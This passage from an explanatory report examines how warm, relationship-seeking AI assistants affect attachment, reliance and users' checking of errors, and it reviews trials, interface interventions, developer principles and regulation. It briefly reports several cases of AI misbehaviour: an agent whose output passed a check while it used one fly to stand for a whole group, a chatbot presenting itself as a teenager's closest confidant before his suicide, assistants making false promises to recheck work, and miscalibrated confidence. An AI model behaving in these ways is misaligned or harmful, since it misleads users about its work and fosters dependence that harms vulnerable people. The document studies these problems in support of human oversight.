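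To see where existing products fall on this scale, the researchers had another model score the replies of 100 language models, released between 2023 and 2025, to 100 prompts. The median model released in 2025 matched a strength of 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39), which is closest to +0.5 among the five strengths in the trial. Scores had been rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, so newer models may have moved closer to the most effective strength or gone past it. The comparison is approximate because a model may respond differently to a test prompt than it would after weeks of conversation with one person.

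A developer therefore cannot assume that only extreme friendliness carries a risk. A business owner might well recoil from an assistant that calls itself their soulmate, but would be more likely to grow fond of one that is pleasant, a little funny and seems interested in the business.

### Enjoying it less and missing it more

In the first session, participants found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because participants gradually found the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the others more so. A developer who asks users which version they prefer after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much those users will enjoy the friendlier version a month later.

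Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the more relationship-seeking models. Perceived understanding, however, fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "liking" and "wanting" diverging, a pattern psychologists know from addiction research, in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

The rise in distress may reflect sadness about the conversations ending more than attachment that grew steadily over the month, so the comparison with addiction needs care. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. The questionnaire asked whether they felt sad that their conversations were "finished this week", which was only really true in the fourth week.

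The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the trial, participants could leave at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in the shorter trial. Some of these goodbyes were probably ordinary politeness. On average, people with relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, although the rate was highest for the moderately relationship-seeking model.

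Over the month, enjoyment and separation distress both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. For another 23%, enjoyment fell while distress rose, which is the combination that worries the researchers. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model are compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. But the researchers sorted people by whether each rating went up or down, however slightly, so the 23% includes some whose feelings barely changed and is not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

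### What reliance means in this trial

The small 2.7-point increase in reliance is the result most relevant to oversight. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance with two statements that participants rated each week. One was about wishing they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions. The other was about having used its information or acted on its advice that week.

Wanting to talk to an assistant is closer to attachment than to reliance. Acting on its advice is reliance, but a questionnaire can't show whether the advice was good. An owner who checked the assistant's figure against a bank statement before using it could agree that they act on its advice as strongly as an owner who copied the figure without checking. The trial didn't measure overreliance, because the researchers did not plant errors or count how many wrong answers people accepted.

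The topic also affected reliance much more than the assistant's manner did. People who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This may simply be because advice about sleep or a difficult boss is easier to act on within a week than an argument about national policy.

Attachment may lead users to check an assistant's work less carefully, because checking can feel disloyal and because they may enjoy the conversation more than the checking. But a month of use also gives them many chances to catch mistakes and learn what the assistant is bad at. The helpfulness ratings suggest that participants could enjoy talking to the warm models without thinking more highly of their work.

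Kirk and colleagues collected data on whether the models could influence people's moral judgements and charitable donations, and plan to publish it separately. The data would show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade, but neither task has right answers the way a cash-flow table does. A direct test would be to plant the same number of errors in the first and fourth weeks and compare how many of them people caught with each version of the model.

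### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gives less support to the idea that an engaging manner makes people dependent. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some spoke to a voice with an engaging personality, and some spoke to a more distant, professional one. The researchers also assigned them personal topics, practical topics such as budgeting, or no topic.

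After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, the researchers found less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use with either voice than with text. This is hard to interpret as a test of warmth, because ChatGPT's text replies contained more emotional cues than even the engaging voice. The adjustment may also hide part of the engaging voice's effect, if that voice led people to talk for longer and this made them more dependent. More of the heaviest tenth of users came from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic than from any other group, and heavy users reported more dependence and less contact with other people. But people who were becoming isolated for other reasons may have chosen to talk for longer.

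Participants in the ChatGPT trial were less lonely on average at the end than at the start. But as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out, the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so their loneliness might have fallen anyway. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, is closer to the owner's situation. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After a month of personal conversations, preference for AI had risen by 11.6% and preference for humans had fallen by 10.3%. Among participants with no set topic, preference for AI rose by 9.5% and preference for humans fell by 5.4%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed practical topics.

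Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that people often begin seeking emotional support unintentionally while using an assistant for something else. For example, someone who asks for help with a tense email may end up venting about a colleague. This argument is reasonable and consistent with the changes among people with no set topic. But the practical group's result suggests that a month of budgeting advice alone does not have this effect. A user who asks only about spreadsheets may become less attached than one who also tells the assistant about losing sleep.

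### Ordinary users and heavy users

Few people seem to gradually form a close relationship with an assistant. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as affection, pet names and requests for support. Among about 6,000 English-speaking heavy users of the voice mode, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs were common in the most emotional tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over periods of up to three months, most users' conversations became no more emotional, but those of small groups became noticeably more or less so.

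Companion apps attract people who are looking for a relationship, so findings from a year of use may reflect the most attached users more than people like the owner. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and they also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. However, among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the share who described theirs as a supportive companion rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%.

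In the same study, people who used the chatbots more also spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and the researchers measured all three together in the second survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, found some evidence for both directions. Using chatbots socially predicted more emotional isolation, measured with a single question, and feeling less connected, measured more broadly, predicted more chatbot use.

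Averages can also miss rare but serious harm. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Shi, Fang and colleagues recount his family's testimony to the US Senate that the chatbot had presented itself as a confidant who knew him better than his own brother did. If an assistant seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would probably not include any cases, but there would be 10,000 among a hundred million users. Kirk and colleagues studied adults from the general population, with a button for reporting harm in every conversation, so their results are limited evidence about a teenager in crisis.

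Studies of people already attached to AI companions describe a more intense pattern. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users tended to express dependency after disclosing their problems and receiving support. The researchers suggest that one companion's expressions of care may have reinforced a participant's reliance on their romantic relationship with it. The "overreliance" in the title is emotional. The study does not measure whether users accepted wrong answers, and someone who depends on a companion for comfort could still check what it tells them.

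### Evidence of benefit

Attachment can also help people, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. Loneliness fell over the week in the control group too, so the chatbot probably did not cause the decline over the week. Knowledge at Wharton describes another experiment from this research, in which an empathetic and friendly chatbot reduced loneliness more than one that was only helpful. A 15-minute conversation with the friendly version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. If designers removed all warmth from assistants to protect oversight, some lonely users would lose this relief.

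Longer trials with control groups have been less encouraging. UBC reports that 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student, or writing a short diary, and only those who texted another student became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games for 21 days among 183 people, and found that the chatbot had no overall effect on their social lives. Participants who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected them more.

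In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to the chatbots found the conversations pleasant. It also describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Older people who live alone may gain more from a chatbot than typical French adults asked to confide in one, but a pilot programme is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

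### When a favourite model disappears

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user called it "my partner in my creative business". Attachment appeared in 48% of the posts that described this dependence and 24% of the others (calculated from the published counts). People may become attached to an assistant they use mainly as a tool, though longer posts also have more room to mention both.

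The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a public protest are likely to be more attached than most. The posts can't show how common such feelings are, or whether GPT-4o's manner caused them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning", but also people with the milder complaint that the new model reasoned less well.

Researchers disagree about what the protest means. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets it as grief at losing an attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. It also cites a warning that users attached to a model may resist its withdrawal, which would be a safety problem if the developer had good reason to withdraw it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users' reasons included their relationship with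 the model, but also doubts about whether the replacement could do the same job and objections to how OpenAI had made the decision.

Both interpretations could be right about different users. Suppose the owner has worked with one model for a year and a new one makes fewer mistakes in cash-flow tables. Attachment might lead the owner to keep the old model and accept more errors. The owner might also know exactly where the old model goes wrong and have good reason to be wary of a replacement whose mistakes are unfamiliar. In the posts about GPT-4o, people described how much they missed it, but not how carefully they had checked its work.

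## Designs and rules meant to prevent overtrust

A company that wants a pleasant assistant but also wants users to check its answers could change the model's language, the interface, or what users know about AI. Ibrahim and colleagues, who group the options this way in their paper on overreliance, suggest training models to convey uncertainty, adding an extra click before a user accepts an answer, and explaining in plain terms how well a model performs. They concede that there is little evidence on how common overreliance on language models is, partly because good measures are lacking. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because the remaining errors will look more convincing.

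An intervention can also make people too suspicious, so a fair test has to count right and wrong answers separately.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they accept an answer, so that they think about the problem themselves. For example, a business owner might have to estimate June's closing balance before the assistant's table appears. If the estimate is far from the assistant's figure, the owner has a reason to check the numbers.

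*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates the current generation of chatbots, tested designs meant to prevent overtrust. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation. Others, called forcing designs, made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it.

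When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, the rates were 30% and 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these questions, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using forcing designs and 8% for those who saw suggestions immediately.

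Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% with forcing, 56% without). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right. Judging from the published averages, people chose the right ingredient in those cases about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex.

Newer tests have been less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. After reading the draft, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to imagine a key step failing, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed". None of the prompts significantly changed overreliance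 compared with clicking "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who imagined failures, so the wording of a prompt may matter.

People can also keep an AI's wrong answer alongside their own. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to employees' questions with help from a model that sometimes invented facts. Forcing designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented facts. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

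The review *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also describes five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests making answers easier to check. For example, if each figure in a cash-flow table linked to the invoice behind it, a business owner could check a doubtful figure in seconds. A paragraph defending the total would give the owner more to read and nothing to compare it with.

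### Hedges and warnings

An assistant can prompt users to check its answers by expressing doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

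First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" reduced users' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, close to the 74.2% accuracy of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), which may make companies reluctant to adopt such hedges. They did not find the system more humanlike, so an assistant can apparently express doubt in the first person without seeming more like a person.

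In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, half of it bad, on law-school admission test questions and on estimating quantities. One version of the advice ended with a general reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted the words the model was least certain of, and a third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning.

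On the law questions, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. The other two versions made people more independent when the advice was bad, but tended to make them ignore good advice too. On the estimates, no version improved the balance, and none significantly changed final performance on either task. Each person saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

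The table compares the tests that counted right and wrong output separately. The figures for forcing cover the choice of ingredient, and the figures for hedges compare answers with and without a hedge.

| Intervention | Wrong output accepted | Right output accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | about 72% → 67% |
| "I'm not sure, but" (Kim and colleagues) | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
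| "It's unclear, but" (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Reminder to verify, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | Fell | Rose |
| Highlighted words or missing answer, law questions (Bo and colleagues) | Fell | Fell, but within the range of chance |

Only the reminder both reduced acceptance of wrong output and increased acceptance of right output, and it did so on one of two tasks. Forcing and first-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong output by about three times as many percentage points as acceptance of right output. Impersonal hedges reduced both almost equally.

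Even if hedging increases rejection of wrong answers three times as much as rejection of right ones, users may still reject more right answers than wrong ones when the assistant is usually right. Suppose it is right in 95 of 100 cases and hedges every answer in the first person. On these figures, the user would reject about 3 more right answers and fewer than 0.5 more wrong ones. If the assistant hedged only 20 answers, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones, the user would reject about 0.5 more right answers and 0.3 more wrong ones. This would keep most of the benefit while causing about a sixth as many additional rejections of right answers.

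### Whether the doubt is informative

A model can hedge selectively only if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence models assigned to their answers was largely unrelated to whether the answers were correct. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore learn little about whether the answer is correct.

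Models differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested models on uncertain clinical information, GPT-5's confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy, while a Mistral model was almost fully confident but right only about half the time. Training can improve the match. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), when a model stated at least 70% confidence in an answer, it was right only 24% of the time before training and 78% of the time afterwards.

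Users also have to understand the signal. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The type of indicator also had a small effect on trust, but this effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on a wrong answer.

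The researchers' interviews with eight users point to a more serious problem. One user took a high-confidence label to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, explaining, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

### Reminders and claims of feeling

Reminders that the user is talking to an AI are meant to dispel the impression of a caring person. They are easy to add, but few users of work assistants believe the assistant is human, and, as with ELIZA, knowing the truth may not remove the impression. The owner who stops checking invoices does not think the assistant is human, but wrongly assumes that it keeps watch between conversations. A message such as "I can't watch your bank account after you close this window" would correct that assumption.

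*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards describing particular risks of using AI for health information, in an experiment with 500 people. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and by more among people who knew less about AI. But they did not make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, and the experiment did not test whether participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Participants preferred AI to a web search for emotional companionship regardless of what they had read, so warnings about false information may do little to reduce attachment.

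Designers could remove cues that make an assistant seem human. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest cutting back on typing indicators and replies that appear word by word where these serve no purpose. Developers would also have to change how the model writes, since removing an assistant's name or avatar would not be enough.

Removing a chatbot's claims to have feelings seems the easiest change for designers to make, since such claims did not increase trust in the chatbot in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. It is less certain how much this would improve oversight, because the evidence that a warm tone makes people accept errors is weak.

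Promises are a clearer case. If the assistant writes "I'll go through the totals again before you submit", the company can either build that check or stop the model from offering it. Removing a false promise removes a bad reason for users to skip their own check, and they lose no actual help. An occasional "we" may not need the same treatment, because there is no good evidence that it makes people check less.

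### A person who answers for the work

Wiles and colleagues suggest that when a company calls its software an employee, reviewers may come to feel that the software is responsible for the errors. Naming a human who answers for each agent's work should counter this, but by itself it may only determine who gets blamed. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

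Their account draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare the average speed of all the fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output. When the researchers traced its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, which happened to be close to average. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another day's data.

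Tracing an agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They argue that a supervisor needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and step in before a failure spreads. An organisation should therefore specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its records, order a rerun or contest a result, and give those people time and training. This is sensible, but the fieldwork did not measure how many more errors these arrangements would catch.

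The named person also needs a rule about passing work on, because escalation adds protection only if the first reviewer has checked the work too. Suppose a document contains 100 errors and each reviewer catches 37% of the errors in any draft they check. Two reviewers catch about 60 errors between them if the first checks the document before passing it on, but only 37 if the first passes it on unread.

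A company could require reviewers to record what they checked, what they found and what they remain unsure about before they refer a case to a second reviewer. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that further review can catch a slip but not an error that reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise. An owner who doesn't understand how loans affect cash flow needs an accountant as the second reviewer, because another person with the same gap would add little. The company could also plant a few known errors to see whether reviewers are checking. All of this takes staff time, which for low-stakes documents may cost more than the errors would.

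### The case for keeping warmth

Safeguards against overtrust work only if people keep using the product that has them. An assistant that hedges, interrupts and is never warm might lose its users to one that is more agreeable and less careful. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were less keen on a system that expressed uncertainty. This argument has some force, but it is also convenient for companies that profit from engagement, and the advantage of a friendly manner may fade, as it did during Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

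Warmth could also improve the assistant's work by encouraging people to disclose more. An owner who expects a sympathetic reply may admit to having missed a tax payment that the assistant otherwise wouldn't know to include. It is less clear that the assistant should seem human, since Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that humanlike healthcare robots can make patients ashamed and less willing to share important information.

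Comfort matters in its own right. Some lonely people feel better after talking to a friendly chatbot, although the longer controlled trials found little lasting benefit, or even harm. A kind word might also help a worried owner concentrate better without making them depend on the assistant.

The best argument is that an assistant can be both warm and frank. It could write, "I know this has been an awful week. The loan isn't revenue, though, so June's income is $20,000 too high." Shi and colleagues found that models trained on varied tones were more honest, which is a reason to train for both qualities, but they didn't test whether people then caught more errors.

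### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the care Anthropic hopes the model will have for users' long-term wellbeing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for warmth and empathy. Both companies reject flattery. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and OpenAI says the facts in an answer should not depend on how a user phrases the question.

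OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on how their models should talk about feelings. OpenAI instructs its models not to pretend to have feelings of their own, and not to make confident claims either way about whether they have subjective experience. Anthropic says that if Claude has something like emotions, it should be able to express them where appropriate, and it particularly wants to avoid training Claude to hide internal states. A Claude model could therefore be freer to tell a user that it enjoyed working on a task. That might be more candid if the model has such states, but it also makes it easier for users to infer personal commitment.

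Anthropic judges a user's reliance on Claude by whether the user would approve of it on reflection. Someone who wants a finished table may be happy never to learn the formulas, but someone who has asked to learn needs a different kind of help. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

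Both sets of rules also cover ordinary work. OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision, and Anthropic wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it. Anthropic also notes that "collaborator", its word for Claude's role, can suggest more shared ownership of the work than Claude usually has. These are intentions, and each company can achieve them only as far as its training succeeds. Neither company sets a limit on how many planted errors users may miss.

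### What the law covers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on their output. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The article generally would not cover an assistant that helps a firm's owner draw up a cash-flow table.

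These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate rule requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It covers ordinary assistants, but users of a product sold as an AI assistant already know that they are dealing with AI.

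Making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much unless it involves real training, which helped Skitka's students more than a prompt to verify. Manheim and Homewood object more broadly that the Act assumes, without evidence, that human oversight works. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the system has already made may do so only as a formality.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

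The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, a business's operations or technical assistance. An assistant used only for bookkeeping would probably be exempt, but a general chatbot that people use for both spreadsheets and personal troubles might not be. Even when the law covers a chatbot, these duties don't address whether a cash-flow table is accurate or whether the user checks it.

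In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike interactive services, meaning those that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The rules would require providers to remind users that they are talking to an AI, prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and step in when they show signs of dependence. They would also forbid providers from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact. A work assistant that only corrects tables would not be covered, but one that also gives its user emotional support every evening might be.
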